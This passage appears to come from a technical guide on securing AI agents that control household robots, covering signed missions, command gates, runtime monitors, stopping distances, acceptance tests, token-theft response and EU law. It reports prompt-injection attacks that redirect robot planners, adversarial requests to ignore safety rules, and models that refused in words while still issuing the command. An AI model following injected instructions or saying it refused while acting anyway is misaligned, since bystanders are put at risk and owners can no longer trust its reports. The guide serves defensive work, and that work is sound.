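Here a is the proposed action, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and t is the time. Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M authorises in that state at that time, and S equals 1 if the action is physically safe. The operator cryptographically signs the mission before the robot starts. The model can propose a new destination, but it can't change the signed one.

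This avoids a problem with labelling inputs on a street full of signs. The gate only compares the proposed destination with the one in the signed mission, so it doesn't need to determine whether a street sign influenced the model. But it protects only what the mission specifies. If the mission is "deliver the medicine" with no destination, a stranger can supply one.

Chepuri and Srivastava made 240 attempts to redirect two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the authorization check rejected all 109 resulting actions. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet connected the check to a simulator or a robot. Comparing each action with a signed list should catch every unauthorized action if the software works. It is harder to write missions that are narrow enough to protect people and still let the robot do its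 job.

### A policy format for physical actions

The same movement can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another, so a policy for movement needs more detail than a pharmacy grant. The format below extends the mission fields in *AuthGuard-R* with a rule about people nearby. The values are illustrative, and none comes from a safety standard.

| Field | Walk to the pharmacy and back | Put down the medicine | Open the front door |
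|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The owner, in the signed errand | The owner, in the signed errand | The owner, for this visit |
| Skill | Navigate | Release an object | Turn the handle and pull |
| Where | One route and the shop | The kitchen table at home | The front door |
| Near whom | Stop if anyone is within 1 m ahead | Nobody within reach of the arm | Only the visitor the owner has approved |
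| Speed and force | 1 m/s, no deliberate contact | 0.2 m/s, light grip | 0.2 m/s, at most 30 newtons |
| Object | The one numbered package | That package only | The door handle only |
| Approval | Once, before leaving | None | Every time, on a separate device |
| Valid for | Until the robot is home | Until the errand ends | 30 seconds after approval |

The robot's permission to walk has to last longer than the 45-minute pharmacy grant. If both expired together, a robot delayed in the queue would not be allowed to walk home.

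Every field has to match, and the gate refuses if a value is missing or unclear. In *AuthGuard-R*, the gate can ask for clarification, but it must not guess, for example by choosing the nearest object when it can't find the named one. It should also give a reason for each refusal, so that the owner can fix a policy that blocks ordinary work.

Each value the gate checks needs a trusted source. The owner sets the destination and the object, and the robot's sensors supply its position and the distance to obstacles. The "near whom" field is the least reliable because a robot can measure how far away someone is much more accurately than it can identify them. A rule that depends on identity is safer if it relies on the owner's approval.

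Some conditions need checking more than once. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00 without disturbing residents during rest periods. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's policies before the robot starts. Another checks the plan against the state of the building before and during the visits, and a third enforces physical safety continuously. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists events that should interrupt an approved action, including a person entering the workspace, excess force and too many retries.

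### How ROSClaw's command gate works

Cardenas and colleagues put their gate in the plugin that joins OpenClaw to ROS 2. A command goes through it like this:

1. The plugin converts the robot's sensor data into a standard form. If a model can't read images, another model describes them in text.
2. The language model receives this observation, along with a list of the robot's functions and its speed limits. The list tells the model what exists but doesn't give it permission to use everything on it.
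3. The model proposes a tool call, such as driving forward at 0.5 m/s.
4. Before the tool runs, the gate checks that the call uses an approved function. For a direct movement command, it also checks that the forward speed is at most 1.0 m/s and the turning speed at most 1.5 radians per second.
5. If the call passes, the plugin sends it to the robot. If it fails, the robot receives nothing, and the model gets the reason so that it can plan something else.
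6. The log records the observation, the proposed call, the decision, the reason and any outcome. It keeps blocked calls as well as completed ones.

On the TurtleBot3, the approved functions were direct movement, navigation to a point, and reading the sensors. The gate blocked changes to the robot's settings because they might have let the agent bypass the speed limit. A separate emergency stop works regardless of what the agent is doing.

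The researchers tested four models on 20 structured tasks, ten open-ended tasks and ten adversarial requests, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. On the TurtleBot3, they ran each task ten times per model. On the G1, they used only ten structured tasks and ran each adversarial request five times.

| Model | Structured tasks completed: TurtleBot3 | G1 | Adversarial requests that led to a blocked command: TurtleBot3 | G1 |
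|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 76.5% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 73.0% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 68.0% | 31% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 54.0% | 43% | 54% |

No blocked command reached a robot, but this is limited evidence that the gate keeps robots safe. The researchers counted a command as outside the policy only when the gate blocked it, so the count would miss any dangerous command that the policy didn't mention. The trials are better evidence of how much the models differ. On the TurtleBot3, the gate blocked commands from Llama 4 nearly five times as often as commands from GPT-5.2, so changing the model can greatly increase how much an owner depends on the gate.

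Telling the model the limits also helps. When GPT-5.2 could not see the numerical limits but they were still enforced, the share of adversarial requests that led to a block rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the share rose from 14% to 22%.

Instructions alone control an agent's actions less reliably than enforcement does. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compared two versions of a planner in simulation. Both had the same prompt, but only one had a check that could block a flawed step before it reached the robots. The check eliminated false commands. Without it, all eight injected faults produced commands to the robots, and six made a robot move.

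### What ROSClaw left to the model

ROSClaw's gate limits which functions the model can use and how fast it can drive the robot directly. The model still interprets the request, chooses the order of the steps and picks any values within the limits. When asked to "shake and bake", an American phrase for hurrying up, Claude turned the TurtleBot3 from side to side and then drove it forward, while Llama 4 only drove it forward for a second. The policy allowed both responses, though either might be unsafe with a toddler on the floor.

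The speed guarantee also doesn't cover navigation. When the model sends a command to navigate to a point, the gate checks that navigation is an approved function, then passes the goal to ROS 2's navigation software, which sets the speed. An owner should set the same speed limit in that software. The model still chooses the destination unless the policy restricts that choice.

Cardenas and colleagues leave it to other software to avoid collisions and limit where the robot may go. The one exception is an optional guard that blocks forward movement when a laser scanner detects something within 0.35 metres. The gate also did not limit repeated attempts, and in 19% of the failures the model kept sending a command that the gate had already blocked. A household could have the robot stop and contact the owner after, say, three blocked attempts.

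### Monitoring an action while it runs

The walk to the pharmacy takes ten minutes, and a lot can change after the gate approves it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool to follow a ROS 2 action from the first request to the final result.

ROS 2 splits each action across five channels. Three are for starting the action, cancelling it and fetching its result, and two report its progress and status. The monitor uses the action's identifier to link these messages so that it can respond correctly. For instance, dropping a progress report that shows a problem would hide the problem while the robot kept moving. The monitor can reject an action before the robot's software accepts it. After that, the monitor has to request a cancellation.

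The researchers tried this on a simulated wheeled base with an arm. Their rules allowed the robot to start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and forbade new arm movements or opening the gripper while driving. When a request to open the gripper arrived two metres into a journey, the unmonitored robot dropped its box, while the monitored robot rejected the request and kept driving. Neither the navigation software nor the arm software could have enforced this rule alone, because neither had enough information about what the other was doing. A household could use a similar rule to keep the robot's hand closed around the medicine until the robot gets home.

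| | ROSClaw's gate | The ROSMonitoring extension |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Each tool call from the model | Each stage of a ROS 2 action |
| When it acts | Before the call runs | Before the action starts and while it runs |
| Response | Blocks the call and gives the model a reason | Rejects the action or requests its cancellation |
| Tested on | Three real robots | A simulated robot |
| What it can miss | Danger that develops after it approves a navigation goal | Commands that the installer hasn't routed through it |

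The two approaches work at different points, so a developer could use both. In the simplest benchmark, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. The check used in that test approved everything, so real rules would take somewhat longer. The delay also adds up when a robot performs many brief actions. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

### Why the fast checks have to be local

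A moving robot keeps going while it waits for an order to stop. The distance it covers before coming to rest is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is its braking deceleration. The table uses illustrative values of 1 m/s for the speed and 1 m/s² for the braking. The 20-second delay is roughly what Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, measured when a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed a robot's actions.

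| Check | Delay | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.05 s | 0.05 m | 0.5 m | 0.55 m |
| Remote | 2 s | 2 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Review by a general-purpose model | 20 s | 20 m | 0.5 m | 20.5 m |

If someone stops one metre in front of the robot, a robot using the local check stops 45 centimetres short of them, while one using the remote check hits them before it starts to brake.

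A remote service can still approve the errand or a door opening while the robot is stationary, but checks for anything that may appear in the robot's path must run locally.

The formula can also set a speed limit. With the same braking and a local check, a robot that has to stop within 0.35 metres can go no faster than about 0.79 m/s. ROSClaw's optional guard uses that distance, but its speed limit is 1.0 m/s. The TurtleBot3 may brake harder than this example assumes, but anyone who copies the settings to another robot should measure that robot's stopping distance, including while it carries a load. A biped may need an extra step or two to stop.

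A local gate on the robot's main computer is fast enough, but anyone with root access can bypass it. The basic speed and force limits are therefore safer on a small separate controller between the computer and the motors. Owners can't easily add such a controller, so buyers should ask whether the robot has one and whether the main computer can reprogram it.

### Harm without a collision

Some humanoid robots have a safety filter, which alters a movement command just before it reaches the motors if the movement would bring the body too close to something. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven filters in simulation and on a Unitree G1, and found that the filters' safety guarantees hold only when their settings suit the task and surroundings. A filter that worked in the maker's laboratory may therefore fail in a narrow hallway.

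Even a perfect collision filter can't determine whether the robot should open the door to a particular visitor, because its inputs are only distances, joint positions and speeds. If the robot opens the front door to the owner's sister and later makes exactly the same movement for a burglar standing in the same spot, the filter receives the same inputs and must either allow both movements or block both. Better settings wouldn't help, because the inputs don't include the visitor's identity.

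Handling objects can also cause harm, even when the robot's path is free of collisions. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

LEASH, the researchers' remedy, uses a fast model to judge the robot's camera images along with the proposed action. The model reviews the task before planning, each action before it starts, and any point within a longer action where the robot opens its gripper or pours. Each approval covers only the task or action under review, so the planner never has standing permission to move the robot. The researchers also gave the planner and the reviewing model the same written safety policy.

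Tests of the system covered 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 tasks with a real robot arm, with one run each. Dangerous near-misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, counted as harm.

| Planner | Harmful simulated runs: without LEASH | With LEASH | Harmful runs on the real arm: without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
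| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.5% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The simulated results for GPT-6 Astra are the most convincing because they cover 276 runs in each condition. By contrast, a score of zero in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%. The researchers didn't test the reviews and the written policy separately. The first review stopped only about half of the unsafe simulated tasks, and the planner, which had the policy in its prompt, refused the rest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions.

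LEASH added about four seconds to an average run of 245 seconds, so it is much more practical than PROTEA, which took at least 25 seconds to check each plan. LEASH still relies on a model's judgement, so it can make errors that a fixed speed limit can't. Within a long action, it reviews only gripper openings and pouring.

The models had a different problem when people were close to the real arm. With or without LEASH, none of the four planners that otherwise did best managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass someone a small knife. In many runs, the movement never started. Refusing is sensible when the object is a knife, but if the household's robot is as cautious when a pharmacist holds out a package, it will fail to collect the medicine.

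A reviewer can't tell from a picture of a visitor at the door whether the owner invited them, so opening the door still needs the owner's approval.

### Stopping a robot that can fall

Cutting power to a wheeled robot usually leaves it standing, but a biped may fall because it needs its motors to stay balanced. It could land on a child or topple into the road. Engineers distinguish between cutting power at once, braking first and then cutting power, and braking while the power stays on. For a humanoid, braking with the power on is usually the best first response. The robot stops walking with both feet on the ground and keeps its balance. It can then sit or kneel before the power goes off.

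Cutting power immediately is still useful when continued movement would be worse than a fall, for example if an intruder controls the legs. The emergency button should therefore work without the main computer, and people near the robot should know that pressing it may make the robot fall.

The right stop also depends on where the robot is and what has gone wrong. These responses would suit the prescription errand:

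| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone steps into the robot's path | Stop walking and stand |
| The link to the home agent fails on the pavement | Move out of people's way, stand and alert the owner |
| The link fails on a crossing | Continue to the nearest safe kerb, then stand |
| The pharmacy grant expires | Stop using the grant and walk home |
| The battery runs low | Sit down in a clear place while there is still power to do so |
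| The main computer breaks the speed or force limits | The separate controller cuts power, even if the robot falls |

Factories have the same problem when someone withdraws a robot's authorization partway through a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that teams should approve the exit states for such cases in advance. For the household, cancelling the errand should therefore leave the robot with only enough authority to reach a safe place.

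Anyone near the robot should be able to make it stand still, but only the owner should be able to restart it. A thief could then stop the robot and steal the medicine it is carrying. That risk seems acceptable because the same rule lets a pedestrian stop a robot that is about to hurt someone.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most concentrate on physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, so there is probably little evidence on whether a robot can stop without losing its balance while someone is interfering with it.

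### Which safety standards apply

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect the robot's safety. The standard is therefore relevant to a hijacked robot arm, but it isn't meant to protect the accounts an agent holds. It also offers little guidance on walking humanoids. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility.

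The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. The standards director of A3, a US automation trade group, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version.

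ISO 25785-1 won't cover the prescription errand even when it is finished, because it applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access and excludes household robots. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots.

China may move sooner on some points. In December 2026, its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026). Each robot would need a unique identifier that nobody can alter, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The confirmation requirement is close to a physical-action policy because it makes a type of contact depend on a person's approval. The proposal still has to go through public comment.

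Manufacturers are already producing humanoid robots, although no suitable standard exists yet. Global Times reports that China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Until there is such a standard, a household buyer has to ask the maker for test results, including the robot's stopping distance with a load, what it does when its connection fails, and how it falls when the power goes off.

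## Testing the system, watching it and responding when it is compromised

A robot's maker can test the robot itself, but only the household, or whoever installs the system, can test it with the particular agent, accounts and front door it will be used with. Testing is safest if the dangerous tests come last.

### Four acceptance tests

| Stage | What is real | Pass condition | Failure it detects |
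|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent and the command gate | The agent finishes ordinary errands, and no forbidden command gets past the gate, even when a value is missing | Gaps in the policy, and steps that are dangerous only in combination |
| Dummy accounts | The agent runtime, credential broker and tokens, with copies of the pharmacy and bank | The agent makes the $14 payment, and after each attack the accounts match a record from before it | Leaked secrets, grants that are too broad, and changes the agent doesn't report |
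| Restrained robot | The body, motors and radios | The robot stops within the distance the policy assumes, keeps hold of the package when its link fails, and obeys the stop control after the tester has revoked every login | Slow stops, ways around the gate, and a stop control that depends on a login |
| Supervised use | Everything, with low limits and a person beside the robot | The robot completes a number of errands fixed in advance, with no payment, door opening or contact that the owner didn't approve | Trouble with real people, real signs and gaps in the Wi-Fi |

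The dummy accounts should be on servers that the tester controls, with a firewall between them and the internet. Telling the agent that it is offline isn't enough. Anthropic told its models they were offline, but a configuration error let them reach real organisations.

During the third stage, a two-legged robot can hang from an overhead frame in a harness that lets it lose its balance but not hit the floor. A padded dummy takes the place of a person. This is also the time to scan the robot for open network services. Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, warns that many ordinary security tools are designed for devices that can tolerate scanning and delays, and a robot may not tolerate them while it is balancing.

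A system can pass many tests in a row and still have a high failure rate. If it completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty trips to the pharmacy without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure on one trip in ten, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 such trips. Few households would supervise that many, so most of the runs have to come from the first two stages. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for different ones.

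The tests also need to be repeated when the system is updated. In Computer Weekly, Janosik recommends staged roll-outs, adversarial testing and a way to roll back for every deployment, because updates change how the system behaves. A new model, skill or firmware version should go through the first two stages again, and through the third if it affects movement. A company that hosts the model may change it without telling the owner, so the owner should choose a fixed version if the company offers one.

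### Why a refusal is not a pass

Suppose a tester posing as the pharmacist emails the agent and asks it to send the medicine to another address, and the agent replies that it can't. This reply doesn't prove that the agent took no action. In the BadRobot experiments, some models refused in words but issued the command anyway. The agent may also have changed the address before it refused, or scheduled a task to change it later.

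The tester has to compare the account and the robot before and after the attack. This covers the account's orders, addresses, saved cards, sent messages, mail-forwarding rules, passwords and open sessions, and the robot's position, grip and any pending navigation goal. The tester should read all this directly from the service and the robot's controllers, never by asking the agent, and should check again after the agent's next scheduled start.

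A decoy password helps find leaks that have no visible effect. The tester gives the agent a password for an account that nobody uses, and any attempt to log in with it shows that the password has leaked.

If the model agrees to the request but the broker or gate blocks it, the system passes, although the owner learns that it depends on that one control. If the model refuses but the address changes anyway, the system fails, and someone reading only the chat would miss it. Each batch of attacks should also include legitimate errands, because a robot that does nothing would pass every attack.

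### IOActive's tests with an AI agent

An AI agent can do some of the adversarial testing. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), from the security company IOActive, describes tests on a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. IOActive worked with Alias Robotics on the tests, which used Cybersecurity AI, the agent that Alias Robotics had earlier installed on a Unitree G1. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the full paper in March.

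For each robot, the agent started with the product's name and access to the machine. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses, and wrote programs to confirm what it found. People guided it and stepped in for safety reasons when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service. Because a human operator was involved throughout, the results don't show what the agent would find alone, although the paper's summary calls the discoveries automated.

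| Robot | Flaws | Most serious findings | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Full administrative control without a login, and one shared login for the whole fleet | One robot in the researchers' hands |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth commands accepted from any nearby device, and exposed company passwords and customer data | Two flaws came only from reading the app's code |
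| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Motor commands and new software accepted without a login | One flaw appeared once and never again |

The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high. IOActive's account is less precise than the paper in places. It describes 177 exoskeleton commands that anyone could run from up to 70 metres away. In the paper, the 177 commands come from decompiled code, and the 70-metre range comes from a data sheet for the window-cleaning robot's radio.

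IOActive also writes that AI compresses "months of expert analysis into hours". The paper reports about seven hours for the agent and estimates 33 hours for experts, but notes that these are not controlled measurements. A separate human team needed about five hours to get similar results on the exoskeleton. Testing five times faster would still help anyone who has to repeat the tests after each update.

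The tests reached other people's property despite human oversight. The lawnmower test listed 267 connected robots on the maker's server and confirmed that it could send them commands. In the exoskeleton test, a program downloaded 20 messages from the maker's support mailbox. An owner who copies the method should first block the maker's servers at the router or get the maker's permission, because reaching other customers' machines may be a crime.

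The researchers contacted all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", and neither account describes a fix from any maker. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published flaws, so an owner who looks up these robots in a vulnerability database may find nothing.

Both companies gain from the conclusions. Alias Robotics develops the testing agent and a defence product for robots, and an EU grant for that product partly funded the research. IOActive ends its account by offering its assessment services. The missing logins are real, but the companies' interest is a reason to discount the paper's claim that robots now need AI agents to defend them. Unique passwords and signed updates would have dealt with much of what the companies found.

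### A log that connects the grant to the movement

Tests can't cover every day of use, so the system also has to keep records that show when something is wrong. For one step of an ordinary errand, the log would contain five linked entries:

| Entry | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person's grant | The pharmacy's authorization server | The owner allows the agent, and through it the robot, to collect one order and spend up to $20 |
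| The agent's decision | The agent runtime | The tool call, the model's version, and the source of each input the model had read |
| The token used | The pharmacy | The token's reference number, the robot's name, and the time |
| The gated command | The command gate | "Close hand on package", allowed, with the rule that allowed it |
| The measured movement | The motion controller | The hand closed over two seconds with a force of 12 newtons |

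All five log entries carry the same errand number. The log should record the token's reference number but never the token, because a log containing tokens would be worth stealing. Each program immediately sends its entries to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. If each entry also includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, deleting an entry leaves a visible break. The clocks must agree to within about a second so that the entries can be put in order.

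Software can watch for missing links and raise an alarm:

| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A token in use, with no decision by the agent | Somebody has copied the token |
| A decision with no grant behind it | The agent is exceeding its authority, perhaps through an old session |
| Movement with no gated command | Something has bypassed the gate, or a person has pushed the robot |
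| A gated command with no movement | A fault, an obstacle, or false sensor data |

A complete chain can still end in something the owner didn't want. An investigator would then look at what the model had read before the decision.

Underhill tells companies to require logs of commands, skills and agent actions when they buy a humanoid. Those logs cover the middle of the chain but omit the grant, the token and the measured movement. The pharmacy's log entries may be hard to get because they belong to the pharmacy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much governance the parties share. An organisation can inspect everything it runs, but once its agents deal with other organisations, it no longer operates all the controls. The household should therefore find out before the first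 errand whether the pharmacy shows customers when and how a token was used.

### The privacy cost

A good log of a home robot also records the home in detail. The Hookii lawnmower that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined had stored more than 8.4 gigabytes, including camera images and a 3D map of the property. It reported its location every 30 seconds, and the owner had no setting to limit this. In 2024, hackers took over another kind of home robot, Ecovacs vacuums, in several US cities and used them to shout slurs through the speakers and chase pets, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*.

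Most of the log can be numbers, such as joint positions, forces and distances. Some pictures are also useful, because numbers alone can't show what was written on a sign that misled the agent. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite the video every minute and keep a few seconds only when the robot releases an object, opens a door or triggers an alarm. The robot can encrypt each clip with a key that lets it add to the archive but not read it. The household can turn off sound recording, delete clips after, say, 30 days, and tell visitors that the robot records.

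Anyone who reads the log can work out when everybody is out, even from the numbers alone. The owner should protect the log as carefully as the door code, and shouldn't send it to the maker by default.

### A token stolen at the start of the errand

The pharmacy grant lasts 45 minutes. Suppose the pharmacy accepts tokens that work on any machine, and malware on the home computer copies the token as the server issues it at 10:00. At 10:12, while the robot is standing in the queue, the log records somebody using the token to ask about the order, although the agent has made no request. An alarm goes to the owner's phone.

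How long the thief can continue depends on how the pharmacy checks tokens. The middle row is for a pharmacy that reuses the result of each check for five minutes.

| How the pharmacy checks the token | Last time it works, if the owner revokes it at 10:12 | Minutes after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the authorization server every time | 10:12 | Almost none |
| Asks, but remembers the answer for five minutes | 10:17 | Up to 5 |
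| Checks only the signature and expiry time | 10:45 | 33 |

In the last case, noticing the theft doesn't make the token expire any sooner. The owner can still phone the pharmacy and ask the staff to hold the order. The token will still pass the computer's check, but the thief won't be able to collect the medicine. If the thief collected it at 10:11, neither the call nor revoking the token will bring it back.

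A shorter-lived token would also help. The robot doesn't need the token during its ten-minute walk, so the home computer could wait until the robot reaches the counter and then request one that expires after five minutes. This requires a working connection at the shop.

### Stopping the robot or revoking access first

At 10:12 the owner urgently needs to stop the robot and revoke the stolen token, and doing one may interfere with the other. If the robot is moving, stopping it should come first. A robot walking at one metre per second covers 30 metres while its owner spends half a minute looking for the right page in the account settings. Stopping it might take two seconds, which adds little to the 12 minutes the thief has already had the token.

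In this incident, a stop that holds until the owner releases it is still a better first step than revoking, even though the robot is already standing still. The malware is on the computer that runs the agent, so the thief may be able to send the robot commands as well.

Revoking logins before stopping the robot can be dangerous if the owner's stop button depends on one of them. If the owner's app, the agent and the thief all use one account in the maker's cloud, logging out every device also logs out the owner. The robot may then keep walking to the last destination it received, and nobody at home can call it back. The stop control should have its own credential that works only for stopping, and the owner should not revoke it until the robot is safe. The restrained-robot test, in which the tester revokes every login and then presses stop, shows in advance whether the stop control still works.

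If the stop doesn't work, someone near the robot has to press the button on its body, so it helps to have the pharmacy's phone number at hand. If two people are at home, one can stop the robot while the other revokes access. A company with a fleet should decide beforehand who will do each task.

### Isolation, new credentials and return to service

Once the robot is standing safely, the owner cuts it off from everything else. Turning off the home Wi-Fi may not be enough. The Hookii lawnmower had its own mobile data connection, and the researchers found no documented way for the owner to disable it. Someone has to fetch the robot from the shop, have it sit down, and switch it off. The owner also has to isolate the home computer, because the theft started there.

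Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may include traces of the malware. A company with trained staff might copy the memory first. A household should usually accept losing those traces, since leaving an infected computer running gives the attacker more time.

Once the system is isolated, the owner should change credentials from a clean device, or the thief may read the new ones. The owner should start with the email account, because it can be used to reset the others, and then replace the bank card, the pharmacy login, the robot's cloud account login, the key for the model service and the Wi-Fi password. At each service the owner should also close open sessions and look for passwords, forwarding rules and accounts that the agent or the thief created. The robot's own key may also need replacing, which only the maker may be able to do.

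Before wiping anything, the owner should copy the logs to a device that stays offline and write down the software versions. The pharmacy, the bank and the robot's maker may delete their records on a schedule, so the owner should ask them on the first day to keep those records. The owner should also save the agent's account of events, but check it before relying on it.

The robot should go back to work only after the owner has reinstalled the software on the home computer and the robot from signed copies and fixed whatever let the thief in. Rolling back to an earlier release is safe only if that release doesn't contain the same flaw. The owner then repeats the acceptance tests, adding a simulation of this theft to the stage that uses dummy accounts, and puts the robot back to work with lower limits. If nobody can find out how the malware got in, the robot can still fetch things, but the owner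 should make the payments and handle the accounts.

### Who may have to answer for the harm

If the thief collected the medicine and the owner missed a dose, several parties might share responsibility, depending on national law, their contracts and the evidence in the log.

| Party | What it may have to answer for | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A careless grant, a missed update or a harmful order | The grant and the original request |
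| Operator, such as a company that runs the robot for the owner | Poor supervision or a slow response | The times of the alarm and the stop |
| Agent developer | A defect in the runtime or a missing security update | The decision entry and software version |
| Robot maker | A defect in the body, radios or stop control | The measured movement and firmware version |
| Credential issuer | A token that was too broad, or a failure to cancel it | The grant and token entries |

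A court might treat a collection in the 12 minutes before the alarm differently from one in the 33 minutes after it, when the owner could have phoned the pharmacy.

Testing, monitoring and response all depend on establishing who or what acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each act by an AI to a responsible human. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can penalize the agent itself. They consider thick identity necessary because agents make many decisions that no person reviews, and penalizing owners won't always prevent the harmful ones.

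Telling agents apart is difficult because they can copy themselves, split and merge. Legal scholars have proposed an "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AIs run. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The company's AIs would have property to lose, which should give them a reason to avoid causing harm.

For the household, the grant of delegated authority already supplies most of the thin identity, since it names the owner. A robot's serial number can help with thick identity, but it identifies only the machine. The model directing the robot may change between errands, and one agent may run several robots, so the log has to record the agent and the model version separately.

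The case for penalising agents directly is weaker here. It assumes that the agent has stable goals and responds to losses, which is doubtful if a sign in the street can redirect it. A thief could also steal an A-corp's certificate, as the thief in this case stole the token.

Current European law places responsibility on people and companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving fault, and Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that it now covers software developers and AI providers. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones generally stay under the previous rules. According to Reed Smith, weak cybersecurity or failure to supply security updates can count as a defect, and companies can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover free and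 open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a claim over OpenClaw might have to target a company that built it into a product.

### Two EU laws and their dates

Manufacturers also have duties under two other EU laws, whether or not anyone sues. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, and the Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines.

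| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation: replaces the current Machinery Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties, including secure design |
| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation: deadline for the Commission to add rules on high-risk AI |

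The Cyber Resilience Act dates come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. Under the Act, a maker must report any flaw in its product that it knows attackers are using, and any severe incident that affects the product's security (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The first warning is due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duty falls on makers, not the household, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page says that "all entities" must report.

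Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty covers robots already on the market, even after the maker has stopped supporting them. Makers must report problems they learn about in old products, but they don't have to search for them. An owner who sends the maker evidence of a break-in may therefore start the 24-hour reporting deadline. The theft of the pharmacy token probably wouldn't start it, because the malware was on a home computer and didn't exploit anything in the robot.

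The later duties generally do not cover a robot sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date, so they will help fewer current owners.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals more directly with the choice between stopping and revoking. Annex III requires that losing the network connection doesn't create a hazard, prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, or make it drop what it is holding. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. A normal stop ends with the power off, which could make a humanoid fall, but the regulation also allows an "operational stop" that keeps the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. It's less clear that the rule on lost connections also covers a robot that is still connected but whose operator has just revoked their own login.

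Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says that unauthorised interference, including a cyberattack, must not create a hazardous situation. An independent body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That might include a learning system that decides when to brake, but not a fixed speed limit in a separate controller. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) records that industry groups asked in January 2026 for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

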